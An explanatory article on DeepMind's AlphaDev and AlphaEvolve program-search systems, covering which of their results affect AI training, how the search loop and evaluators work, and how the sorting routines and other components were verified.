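# AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve: machine-found improvements to the systems that train AI models, and how each was checked

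## The two systems and the parts of AI training they changed

AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve are AI systems that search for better computer programs. Google DeepMind presented AlphaDev in June 2023 and AlphaEvolve in May 2025. AlphaDev found shorter routines for sorting a few numbers. AlphaEvolve's results include a way to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, a better way to divide up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, and a simpler version of a circuit in Google's AI chips.

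Some of these improvements are now used in the systems that produce newer AI models. An engineer deciding whether to accept one has to check that it computes the right result and, separately, that it is faster. Passing both checks does not establish that the resulting model is safe.

### What happens in a training run

A large language model such as Gemini consists mostly of an enormous set of numbers, called parameters, whose values are set by training. The values start out close to random, and training then repeats one cycle many times. The computers pass a batch of text through the model, which predicts each next piece of the text. They compare the predictions with the actual text and work out, for each parameter, whether raising or lowering it would have reduced the error. Then they adjust each parameter slightly in that direction and fetch the next batch.

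Most of the arithmetic in this cycle is matrix multiplication, which multiplies one large grid of numbers by another. One chip would take far too long, so operators spread the work across many accelerators, which are chips built for machine-learning arithmetic, such as graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). In a recent round of MLPerf Training, an industry speed test, Google ran one job on 8,192 TPUs. Because so many chips repeat the same few operations, a small saving in one operation adds up over the whole run.

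Inference, which comes after training, is the use of the finished model to answer users. It uses much of the same arithmetic as training and often the same chips, but making inference faster does not make the next model faster to train.

A training run depends on several layers of software and hardware, and a component is one replaceable part of any layer. Library routines are small ready-made functions for common tasks such as sorting a list. Programmers of all kinds use them, mostly in programs unrelated to AI.

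A kernel is a small program that performs one computationally heavy operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. The accelerator's fastest memory cannot hold two large matrices at once, so the kernel splits them into tiles and processes the tiles in turn. The tile size affects how long this takes but does not change the mathematical operation. Google's engineers write kernels for Gemini in Pallas, an extension of JAX, the software framework they use to build the models.

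A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a particular chip. Google's machine-learning compiler, XLA, does this in stages, each of which produces an intermediate version of the program closer to the hardware. Engineers read these versions when debugging but rarely edit them by hand.

The job scheduler works at a level above the individual chip, deciding which machine in a data center runs which job. Google's scheduler is called Borg. Bad placement strands resources, because a machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job even if half of its processor time is free.

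The accelerator itself is at the bottom, and its circuits do the multiplying. Chip designers describe these circuits in a hardware language such as Verilog, and software called synthesis tools turns the description into a layout of logic gates. Once the factory has made the chip, engineers cannot replace a bad circuit with a software update, as they can a bad kernel.

### How the two systems work, in outline

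AlphaDev learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) treats writing a program as a single-player game. Each move adds one assembly instruction, a low-level processor command, and the reward depends on whether the program gives the right outputs and on how short or fast it is. AlphaDev extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaTensor, also built on AlphaZero, had already used the same approach to find ways of multiplying matrices (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*).

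AlphaDev starts with no example programs and is not a language model. It contains a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, but this one processes assembly instructions rather than English. Training took at most two days. The team translated its routines for sorting three, four and five items from assembly into C++, and the LLVM compiler project accepted them into libc++, its standard C++ library. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, also describe a faster routine for hashing, which turns a piece of data into a short code for quick lookup. Google released that routine in its open-source library Abseil.

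AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to improve a working program supplied by the user (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The user marks the parts that may change and supplies a second program that scores each new version. Gemini proposes edits, and the programs that score well become the basis for the next round. The May 2025 version combined Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and so yields many candidates, with the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, also paired a language model with a scoring program but changed only one short function at a time (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*).

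The difference in method affects which programs each system can work on. AlphaDev works on short sequences of processor instructions, and Mankowitz and Michi acknowledge that the approach runs into limits as programs grow. AlphaEvolve can revise hundreds of lines in any programming language, including the Verilog of a chip design, if someone can write the scoring program.

### Terms for judging a component

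That scoring program, called the evaluator, runs each candidate and returns its scores. The search has no other information about whether a candidate succeeded. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, explains that the user typically provides the system's evaluator.

A specification states exactly what a component must compute. A sorting routine, for example, must return the same items in ascending order. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the evaluator itself the specification, which is reasonable when the score captures the entire problem. For a component that will go into production, it is safer to distinguish the two, because an evaluator may test only some of the possible inputs, or measure only speed, and a candidate that breaks the specification can then still score well.

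A change can meet a specification in several ways. Two programs or circuits are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every permitted input, so an engineer can compare a rewritten part with the old one. A change is correct by construction if it can only select among options that are already valid, such as different tile sizes. Other changes, such as a new training recipe, have no specification, so they can only be judged by training a model and measuring the result.

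A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed scoring method, which makes results comparable. MLPerf Training, for instance, sets a quality level and measures how long a system takes to train a model to that level; the job on 8,192 TPUs took 1.70 minutes. Mankowitz and colleagues also use the term "human benchmarks" for the best routines people had written, which they compared with AlphaDev's.

Held-out data are test cases that engineers keep out of the search and use afterwards to check whether a gain carries over to new cases. For the Gemini kernel, Google's engineers collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users needed, gave half to AlphaEvolve, and kept the other half for the test.

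### Which results touch training

The table covers AlphaDev's sorting routines and five results from AlphaEvolve. Its last column records only what the developers have stated. A heuristic is a rule that picks a good option quickly without guaranteeing that it is the best one.

| Result | Layer | Kind of check | Deployed? | Do the developers say that it is used to train Gemini? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
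| Sorting three to five items (AlphaDev) | Library routine | Exhaustive testing on short sequences | Yes, in LLVM libc++ | No |
| Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications (AlphaEvolve) | None yet; a mathematical algorithm that a kernel could in principle use | Algebraic identity | No deployment reported | No |
| Tile-size heuristic (AlphaEvolve) | Kernel | Correct by construction; speed measured on held-out shapes | Yes | Yes |
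| Job-scheduling heuristic (AlphaEvolve) | Job scheduler | Correct by construction; simulation and held-out workloads | Yes, across Google's fleet | No; it frees general computing capacity |
| Attention kernel (AlphaEvolve) | Kernel, edited in the compiler's intermediate code | Random inputs during the search, then expert confirmation for all inputs | No deployment reported | No; tuned for inference on GPUs |
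| TPU circuit (AlphaEvolve) | Accelerator | Functional equivalence, with review by TPU designers | Integrated into the design of a then-upcoming TPU | No; it could help through the chip |

Only the tile-size heuristic has a reported effect on Gemini's training. Novikov and colleagues report that it is in production and reduced Gemini's overall training time by 1%. It is the only result in the table that supports the broader claim in Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that AlphaEvolve improved the training of "the large language models underlying AlphaEvolve itself".

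The Gemini kernel does not use the 48-multiplication algorithm, although both concern matrix multiplication and appeared in the same announcement. The algorithm is a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, with one multiplication fewer than a method that goes back to Volker Strassen's work of 1969. The kernel performs the same mathematical operation as before and is faster because it uses better tile sizes. Neither Novikov and colleagues nor Google DeepMind reports that the 48-multiplication algorithm has been used to train any model.

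The scheduling heuristic helps training only indirectly, if at all. Borg applies it across Google's whole fleet, so the capacity it recovers might go to a training run or to any other job. Google has not published a breakdown. The heuristic also weighs only processor time and memory, not accelerators, so the recovered capacity can't be assumed to provide an equal amount of extra capacity for training models.

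How much the TPU circuit matters for AI training depends on which chip contains it and what that chip is used for. Novikov and colleagues describe a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits, and they add that synthesis tools later in the design process found the same improvement independently. A year later, in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean described a "counterintuitive" circuit design that had gone into the silicon of Google's next-generation TPUs. It is unclear from the update whether this is the same circuit or a later one. Google's newest TPUs come in two versions, one for training and one for inference, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Google Cloud debuts new AI chips, tools for building agents*, and a circuit used only in the inference chip would do little for training.

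Novikov and colleagues tuned the faster attention kernel for one model that serves users on GPUs, and they do not report deploying it. It is the result most likely to be mistaken for a change to training, because attention is the central calculation in a transformer during both training and inference, and the 2025 announcement lists the kernel under a heading that mentions both.

AlphaDev's sorting routines are general library code. Software that supports a training run may well call them, as much other C++ software does. Mankowitz and Michi say the routines are used in "AI applications across industries", which is a claim about how widely the library is used, and they report no effect on the training of any model.

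Google has since extended AlphaEvolve's use. The 2026 update calls it a regular tool in TPU design and lists further gains in caching and database storage, but gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. It also reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, so the system now affects training outside Google too. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). InfoQ (2026) pointed out that every performance figure in the announcement came from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks.

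Outsiders can read the sorting code in libc++ and check the 48-multiplication algorithm, because Google published both. For the kernel, the scheduler and the chip, they have to rely on Google's account, and that includes the one entry marked "yes" in the table's last column.

These differences determine how well the phrase "training their successors" fits each system. A successor is a later AI model trained with infrastructure that an earlier AI system helped improve. AlphaEvolve fits fairly well because Gemini models proposed the tile-size heuristic, which speeds up the training of later Gemini models, and those models can in turn power a later AlphaEvolve. People still choose the problem and write the evaluator. Novikov and colleagues call the present gains "moderate" and say this loop takes months.

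The phrase fits AlphaDev poorly. Its developers trained it from scratch to play a game with processor instructions, and Gemini was not built from it. If AlphaDev's routines have run during a later model's training, they were a few lines in a library that millions of programmers share.

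## Setting up a search: how AlphaEvolve proposes, scores and keeps programs

An engineer starts a search by putting two comment lines, `# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` and `# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END`, around the code that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. Everything outside them stays fixed. The marked code must be complete enough to run, but Novikov and colleagues note that it can be crude, even a function that just returns a constant.

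The evaluator, usually a Python function named `evaluate`, returns one or more named numbers that AlphaEvolve tries to increase. To shorten running time, the engineer has the function return the time with a minus sign. For a mathematical problem, the function may be only a few lines long. To find the largest graph (a network of points and links) with some property, for example, `evaluate` runs the program to get a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. For other problems, `evaluate` may have to train and test a machine-learning model.

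### One pass through the loop

AlphaEvolve then repeats the following steps:

```
database = first version and its scores
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = choose programs from database
    prompt = task + parent + examples + their scores
    edit   = language_model(prompt)
    child  = parent with the edit applied
    scores = evaluate(child)
    add child and scores to database
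return the best program
```

An invented example shows what happens in one pass. Language models train on sequences of a fixed length, so a program must pack documents of different lengths into them and fill the gaps with padding, which wastes accelerator work. A valid packing contains every document exactly once and never overfills a sequence. `evaluate` checks this first and returns −1,000 if the packing is invalid. Otherwise it returns the share of the space that holds text and the negative of the packing time in seconds.

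The first test has seven documents, with lengths of 5, 7, 5, 2, 4, 3 and 4, and each sequence holds 10. The engineer's first version starts a new sequence whenever the next document does not fit in the current one, so it needs five sequences and fills 60% of the space. An earlier pass produced a better program, which puts each document in the first sequence with enough room. It needs four sequences and fills 75% of the space.

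AlphaEvolve now picks the 75% program as the parent and includes the first version in the prompt, along with both programs' scores. Gemini proposes sorting the documents from longest to shortest before packing them. The child needs only three sequences (7 and 3, 5 and 5, 4 and 4 and 2) and fills them completely. It therefore goes on to a slower test with a million documents, where it fills 98% of the space in 52 seconds, compared with 94% in 40 seconds for the parent. The child enters the database with scores of 0.98 and −52, and later passes can choose it as a parent.

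Another child program might fill every sequence by leaving out the documents that fit badly, and the validity check would reject it. Sorting changes the order in which the model reads its training text, which could affect what it learns, but neither score measures this change in order. If the order matters, the engineer has to add it to the evaluator.

The real system writes each edit as the exact code to remove, followed by its replacement. For short programs, users can ask for a complete rewrite instead. They can also add equations, code or research papers to the prompt, and supply alternative wordings that AlphaEvolve picks from at random to make the proposals more varied. Optionally, the language model also suggests instructions for its own prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a second database alongside the programs. Many passes run at once, because Novikov and colleagues designed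 the system to test as many ideas as possible within a budget, even if any single pass takes longer.

### Choosing what to evolve

In the packing example, the engineer wants the evolved program itself. In mathematics, the goal is often an object, such as an arrangement of spheres. AlphaEvolve can evolve a description of the object directly, a constructor function that builds the object from scratch, or a search program that has a fixed amount of time to look for a good object.

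Novikov and colleagues suspect that constructors work better for highly symmetric objects, because short code can describe them, and that search programs work better for irregular ones. For many of their mathematical problems, they chained search programs. Each new program had a fixed time limit, for example 1,000 seconds, and started from the best object the previous best program had found. Early programs in the chain tended to make large gains from a poor start, and later ones tended to make fine adjustments.

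This choice determines what needs checking afterwards. AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication algorithm by evolving a search program, and nobody needs to trust that program because anyone can check the algorithm it produced. For the tile-size heuristic, however, the evolved code itself went into production, where it has to handle matrix shapes that were not part of the search.

### Designing the scores

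Engineers control the search mainly through the score. *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide in the documentation for Google Cloud's version of AlphaEvolve, lists four ways to produce one. The evaluator can calculate the score from the program's output, time the program on the hardware where it will run, use a simulation or another repeatable stand-in, or test a model on held-out data. Many projects guide the search with a method that uses few resources, then confirm the winning programs with one that uses more.

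The same program should get the same score every time. Timings vary from run to run, so the guide recommends warming up the hardware and taking the best of several measurements. Scores should also rise gradually, because a pass-or-fail test doesn't show whether a program is getting closer. In the search for matrix-multiplication algorithms, the number of multiplications is a whole number that seldom changes, so Novikov and colleagues also scored the fraction of random starting points from which a program reached its best result.

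Correctness works better as a requirement than as one score among several. Google Cloud advises giving an incorrect program a failing score no matter how fast it is, and calls this the main defense against programs that exploit the metric.

Tests that need a lot of computing are best arranged in a cascade, in which a program reaches each harder test only if it did well enough on the easier ones. In the packing example, the test with seven documents screened out weak programs before the test with a million. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single candidate, but the work has to run in parallel, or new generations arrive too slowly. Google Cloud suggests keeping each evaluation to roughly ten minutes. Both are possible at once, since 600 machines can do 100 hours of computing in ten minutes, but few users have that many machines.

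An evaluator can return several scores. The 94% packing program is faster and the 98% program wastes less space, so neither beats the other on both counts. Programs that no other program beats on all scores form the Pareto frontier, and the cloud service can draw parents from it. Google Cloud recommends three to five scores at most. With more, nearly every program is the best at something, so the scores no longer guide the search.

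Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on extra measures often helped even when they cared about only one. They suggest this may be because programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, and more varied examples in the prompt lead to more varied proposals.

When a quality such as simplicity is hard to put into a formula, AlphaEvolve can ask a language model to grade programs on it, then either add the grade to the scores or discard programs that fail. This was a side feature in 2025, and Novikov and colleagues say they had not optimized the system for it. Google Cloud now advises against using a language model's raw grades to score programs during a search because they are slow, noisy and easy to exploit. It suggests instead having an expert pick the better program from each of many pairs, fitting a statistical model to those choices, and using that fixed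 model as the score.

AlphaEvolve needs an automatic evaluator to search, which Novikov and colleagues call its main limitation. This requirement rules out problems that depend on manual experiments. Google Cloud also rules out problems in which a person has to judge each solution. A team with such a problem has to build a simulation or some other stand-in first, and the search can be only as good as that stand-in.

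### Deciding which programs to keep

AlphaEvolve's database draws on two older methods from evolutionary computing. It is a compromise between always editing the current best program, which soon produces minor variations on one idea, and picking parent programs at random, which wastes most of the search's effort.

MAP-Elites sorts programs into groups by some characteristic, such as length or running time, and keeps the best program in each group. It can therefore keep a long program that scores moderately well even if a short one scores higher, and a later edit to the long program may make it the best overall. Google Cloud says the database in its cloud service keeps the best program for each score.

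The island model divides the programs into separate populations that evolve mostly on their own, so an early success on one island cannot crowd out different approaches on the others. If an island falls behind, the usual remedy is to empty it and restart it with a good program from another island.

### What the 2025 version needed, and which parts helped

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used the same basic loop with much tighter limits. The table follows the comparison by Novikov and colleagues.

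| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can evolve | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on accelerators if needed |
| Language-model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small; larger ones did not help | Leading models; better ones help |
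| Material in the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, background and feedback |
| Scores | One | One or several |

The rows on evaluation time and samples matter most for AI training. At these upper limits, the two systems could spend similar amounts of time on evaluation. A million tests of 20 minutes take about 330,000 processor-hours, and 3,000 tests of 100 hours take 300,000 compute-hours. AlphaEvolve spends that time on far fewer and better candidates, so it can work on components that need testing on real accelerators, such as the Gemini kernel, whose tile sizes Google's engineers timed on TPUs.

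Novikov and colleagues tested the mix of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, among other features, in ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much worse it does. The two test tasks were the search for matrix-multiplication algorithms and a problem about kissing numbers, which are the numbers of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping.

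The AlphaEvolve paper tests five reduced versions of the system on the matrix task. The first had no evolution and gave the language model the same initial program every time. The second left the background material out of the prompt, and the third switched off the evolving instructions. The fourth could change only the function that measures the error of a candidate solution. The fifth used a single small language model. On kissing numbers, the paper tests only the first two. It reports three runs of each version with different random seeds and plots the average score against the share of the computing budget used.

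The full system did best on both tasks, and Novikov and colleagues conclude that every part made a significant difference. But three runs are few for such a random process, and both tasks come from mathematics, so the results may not apply to kernels or schedulers. The ablations also didn't test the cascade, the use of several scores, or the choice of MAP-Elites and islands over a simpler database. Someone setting up a new search has good reason to include evolution and background material, but much less evidence on how to configure the rest.

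### The Google Cloud service

Google first offered AlphaEvolve to outside customers as a private preview in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025) and released it generally seven months later. Google runs the language models, the program database and the software that builds the prompts. Customers have to design and run the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. The customer's software requests a candidate, tests it, and sends back the scores, along with short notes on what went wrong if they would help the next attempt. The test can therefore run on any hardware the customer has. For example, Oak Ridge National Laboratory compiled and checked candidate GPU kernels on its Frontier supercomputer (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone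 on Google Cloud*, 2026).

This arrangement also means the customer runs code that no person has read. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends scanning each candidate before running it, to catch commands that could execute hidden code, and stopping it after 30 minutes at most.

A search covers 100 programs by default and 100,000 at most, and can last up to seven days. No more than 30 candidates can be in progress at once, so if each evaluation takes ten minutes, a search can score at most 180 programs an hour. Most of the customers Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote needed far fewer programs than the maximum. The retailer Coolblue reports about 200 iterations for a sales-forecasting program, and Klarna nearly 6,000 candidates over three weeks for its training pipeline. These figures are self-reported, but they are consistent with the earlier claim that thousands of samples are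 enough.

Users can combine two language models and set how often the service calls each one. If they choose none, the service uses a default. Google Cloud lists three changes to that default between June 30 and October 26, 2026, starting from Gemini 2.5 Flash and ending with Gemini 4 Argon. An existing experiment keeps its model, but a new one with the same settings may use a different model. Naming the model avoids this difference when comparing two searches.

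Google also supplies add-ons that let a coding assistant set up and run a search. Unlike the service itself, they support only Python, and Google has tested them on just one marked block at a time, according to Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*.

The API reference also advises against starting from a program that is already close to optimal, because there is little left to gain. This is a problem for AI training, where experts have usually spent years tuning the components that matter most. But the rule is not firm, since AlphaEvolve sped up the compiler's code for the attention kernel even though Novikov and colleagues describe that code as already highly optimized.

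### Open versions, and what the search changes

Outside researchers have built open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve (by Asankhaya Sharma) and CodeEvolve (by Henrique Assumpção and colleagues). Because these systems are open, researchers can record every program a search produces and study where the gains came from.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, did this for 121 runs of OpenEvolve and three similar systems, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. Each run lasted 100 iterations. Across the runs, they used five language models on 16 tasks, six from mathematics and ten from programming contests. The study did not include AlphaEvolve, and none of the tasks was a component of AI training, so the findings are only a guide to what to look for in an AlphaEvolve run.

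A language model sorted each edit into one or more of nine types, and its labels mostly matched people's labels for a sample of 200 edits. The most common type was hyperparameter tuning, changing numerical settings without changing the method. Other types were more likely to raise the score. Edits that made the code more efficient had 1.61 times the odds of raising it, and changes to the program's overall structure had 1.55 times the odds. Adding an outside software library had the highest figure, 3.58, but that figure is based on 104 edits, and this was the only type the language model did not label reliably.

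In the median run, about 30% of the lines the language model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Most of the budget went to programs that contributed nothing to the final result, and the winning program was typically only four to six edits away from the first version.

To test whether successes were repeatable, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program and sent each one to a language model ten more times. The typical reply was a different program that ran correctly and reached 76% of the original score. An engineer who reruns a search should therefore expect different code, perhaps with a smaller gain, and will need to check it from scratch.

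Programs that scored higher during the search did not always do better on new cases. The contest problems have public and private tests, and only the public tests guided the search. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of these problems, improving on the public tests in ways that did not hold up on the private ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

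On the mathematical tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run, kept their structure, and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method, using only 24 evaluations per program. Of the 15 tuned programs that they compared with the full run, 13 matched or beat its best score. In the most extreme case, the search had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

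Engineers could run the same test on many components with little effort. If a tuned intermediate program does as well as the final one, the engineer can deploy the simpler version and has less new code to check.

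## Testing every case: AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five items are a few dozen processor instructions long, and an engineer can fully check that they sort correctly with 13, 75 and 541 tests respectively. It is much harder to tell whether they are the fastest available, and programmers began to dispute this within a week of the announcement.

These short routines matter because one large sort may call a three-item routine many thousands of times. A library sorts a long list by splitting it into smaller and smaller parts, then uses the short routines to sort the smallest parts directly.

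### How AlphaDev builds a routine

Mankowitz and colleagues designed a game in which each move adds one instruction. The game's state consists of the list of instructions chosen so far and the contents of memory and the registers (small storage slots inside the processor) after those instructions run on a fixed set of inputs.

After each move, the game runs the unfinished program on the test sequences and compares the outputs with the correctly sorted sequences to calculate the correctness reward. The game ends after a limited number of moves. One wrong instruction can break an otherwise correct program, so good programs are hard to find by making small random changes.

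AlphaDev chooses each instruction using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations first. A neural network guides the search by predicting which instructions look promising in the current state and how well the finished program is likely to do. The search first follows the promising instructions, then shifts towards the continuations with the best predicted outcome. AlphaDev then picks its next instruction at random, favoring those the search visited most often. Training adjusts the network so that its initial predictions come closer to the results of the search, and later searches spend less time on poor instructions.

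The network predicts correctness and running time separately. Because it can estimate the running time, the team had to time fewer than 0.002% of the generated programs on a real processor.

### Sorting three items

The best human routine for three items was a sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparators. A comparator looks at two positions and puts the smaller value first. For positions A, B and C, the network has three of them:

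```
1. put B and C in order     (now B ≤ C)
2. put A and C in order     (now C holds the largest)
3. put A and B in order     (now A holds the smallest)
```

On an x86 processor, each comparator takes four instructions. The first copies one value to a spare register, and the second compares the two values. The other two are conditional moves, which copy a value only if the comparison gave a certain result. The spare copy preserves a value that the second conditional move uses and the first may overwrite. Three comparators take 12 instructions, and loading the items from memory and storing them takes six more, for a total of 18.

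AlphaDev's routine has 17 because of a shortcut that Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move. Let A, B and C now stand for the values after step 1, so that B is at most C. Steps 2 and 3 produce these results:

```
smallest = min(A, B, C)
middle   = max(min(A, C), B)
largest  = max(A, C)
```

Since C cannot be smaller than B, min(A, B) is the smallest of the three values. In the usual code, step 3 begins by copying min(A, C) into another register in case it is the smallest. But min(A, C) can be smaller than B only if it is A, and that register already holds A, so AlphaDev's routine leaves out the copy.

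If the items are 5, 9 and 2, step 1 swaps the last two, so A is 5, B is 2 and C is 9. The shortened formulas then give 2, 5 and 9. Without step 1, B would be 9 and C would be 2, and the same formulas would give 5, 9 and 5, losing the 2.

This dependence on an earlier step is easy to miss. The programmer Justine Tunney (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, translated the published fragment into working assembly, ran it on 3, 1, 2 and got 2, 1, 3. She correctly concluded that the fragment is a building block and cannot sort by itself. But her example fails because her translation reverses the comparison, so it works only if the second and third items arrive in descending order. The missing earlier step is not the cause, since 1 and 2 are already in order. The C++ version of the step, which she quotes from LLVM's library, sorts 3, 1, 2 correctly.

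AlphaDev found a similar shortcut, the copy move, in a network for eight items. At one point in that network, D is always at least min(A, C), so max(B, min(A, C)) can replace max(B, min(A, C, D)). This also saves one instruction.

### Why a finite test is enough

Three 32-bit integers can take 2⁹⁶ combinations of values, far too many to test. But the routine only compares values and moves them. Two inputs with the same relative order, such as 5, 9, 2 and 50, 51, −7, give the same result at every comparison, so the routine moves their items to the same places. If it sorts one correctly, it also sorts the other correctly.

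Testing one example of each possible ordering is therefore enough. Three items have six orderings if all are different. If exactly two are equal, there are three ways to choose the pair, and the pair can be smaller or larger than the remaining item, which gives another six. The case where all three are equal brings the total to 13.

For more items, the number of orderings with k distinct values is the number of ways to divide the items into k groups of equal values, multiplied by the k! possible orders of the groups. Adding these up for every k gives 1 + 14 + 36 + 24 = 75 orderings for four items. Five items have 541 orderings, six have 4,683, and eight have 545,835.

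The argument depends on the code using the values only in comparisons and moves. This reduction doesn't apply to a routine that multiplies its inputs, so the matrix-multiplication result needs an algebraic proof. The argument also assumes that the values can be ordered. Floating-point numbers include a special value, NaN ("not a number"), that can't be ordered, and the C++ standard guarantees nothing about sorting a list that contains one.

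### Whether ties need their own tests

Leaving out ties would reduce the 13 tests to 6, the 75 to 24 and the 541 to 120. Ullrich and Hack leave them out in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2024), which describes a later search for short sorting routines. They argue that the order of equal items does not matter, so a routine that sorts every arrangement of different numbers must also sort lists with ties.

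This argument has a gap. Equal items can go in either order, but the routine still has to put them somewhere, and some conditional moves do nothing when two values are equal. Here is an invented routine for two items:

```
if a < b:  low = a,  high = b
if a > b:  low = b,  high = a
```

It sorts 1, 2 and 2, 1 correctly. Given 5, 5, it runs neither line, so `low` and `high` keep their previous values. Ullrich and Hack's search allowed only these two kinds of conditional move, "if less" and "if greater". The three-item routine they print as an example handles ties correctly, but that does not show that every routine they found does.

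AlphaDev's tests did include ties. Mankowitz and colleagues explain in the supplement to their paper that the reward calculation ran each candidate on every ordering, with ties allowed. Tests for new sorting routines should also include ties, since they add only seven cases for three items.

### Testing with only zeros and ones

For larger sorts, the team looked for a way to run fewer tests. According to the zero-one principle, a classic result, if a sorting network correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones, it correctly sorts every list. A network for eight items therefore needs at most 256 tests.

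The documentation for djbsort (2026), a sorting library, gives the reason. Suppose a network wrongly puts 27 before 18. If we replace every input of 27 or more with 1 and every smaller input with 0, the network will put a 1 before a 0, so the tests with zeros and ones would have caught the mistake.

AlphaDev can place a conditional move anywhere, so its programs are not always sorting networks. The supplement contains a 26-instruction program that correctly sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. Working through its instructions gives 2, 2, 3, 4, losing the 1 and duplicating the 2. When different numbers are all replaced by 1, comparisons between them become ties, and in this program those ties happen to trigger the moves that make the result correct.

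Mankowitz and colleagues then proved a narrower version of the principle, which requires an extra check on each conditional move during the tests with zeros and ones. If the last comparison before the move was a tie, the value that would be copied and the value it would replace must both equal the tied value. A program that passes this check and sorts every list of zeros and ones is correct for all inputs. With this shortcut and some changes to the learning method, a variant of AlphaDev shortened the sort for six items by three instructions, for seven by two and for eight by one.

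### What the team tested and what it proved

The paper uses several kinds of evidence, and they do not all support equally strong conclusions.

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The assembly routines for three to five items are correct | Tests on every ordering, including ties | Proof for all inputs that have an order |
| No routine for three items has fewer than 17 instructions | A search through about 10³² programs, with shortcuts, taking more than three days | Proof for the kinds of instruction searched |
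| The routine for decoding VarInt numbers is correct | Tests on 80 inputs | Correct on common cases |
| The C++ version is correct and faster | Code review and benchmarks | Strong evidence, but for different code |

VarInt is a compact way to store whole numbers, used in Google's Protocol Buffers format. Each byte holds seven bits of the number, and the eighth bit shows whether another byte follows. On single values, AlphaDev's decoder takes about a third as long as the human version. Its 80 test inputs cover common uses but not every number. A 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an engineer could test the decoder on all of them before deploying it.

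Mankowitz and Michi report that the hashing routine was 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. It is harder to judge than a sorting routine because a hash, unlike a sorted list, has no single right answer. A hash function can be good as long as different inputs rarely get the same hash. Engineers can estimate how often inputs share a hash from samples, but they can't determine it by testing 13 cases.

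The exhaustive tests that the team released cover the assembly routines, but people who use the library run a C++ translation of those routines. Its compiled instructions vary with the processor and compiler version. To check the compiled code, someone would have to run the same ordering tests on it.

The sorting library djbsort has tools that automate a check of this kind. They reduce the compiled library's instructions to minimum and maximum operations and prove that those operations sort every possible input. Because djbsort sorts by repeatedly merging sorted lists, the tools can check each merge separately with very few tests. Checking a merge of three items with five, for example, takes only four tests. On a large server, the tools verified four versions of the library at every length up to 128 in about a minute and a half.

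### How much shorter and faster

Mankowitz and colleagues ran AlphaDev on two types of routine. A fixed sort handles lists of one length, while a variable sort handles every length up to a maximum, so it needs different paths through the code for different lengths.

| Routine | AlphaDev's instructions | Best human routine's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 |
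| Variable sort, up to 3 | 21 | 33 |
| Variable sort, up to 4 | 37 | 66 |
| Variable sort, up to 5 | 63 | 115 |

For fixed sorts, the team used program length as a substitute for speed. Among correct programs for three to seven items, the correlation between length and running time was at least 0.98. For variable sorts, the correlation was close to zero for up to four items and −0.68 for up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster.

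The team therefore ran separate searches for variable sorts, using measured time. For each measurement, they ran a program on 10,000 random inputs. For the final comparison with the human routines, they used 100 machines and took the fifth percentile of the results, because interference from other programs usually increases the measured time. By this measure, AlphaDev's variable sorts took 4% to 6% less time than the human ones, a much smaller gain than their lengths in the table might suggest.

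In a programming-contest problem from the same paper, AlphaDev's program was faster than the human one, although it had 29 instructions instead of 13. It replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

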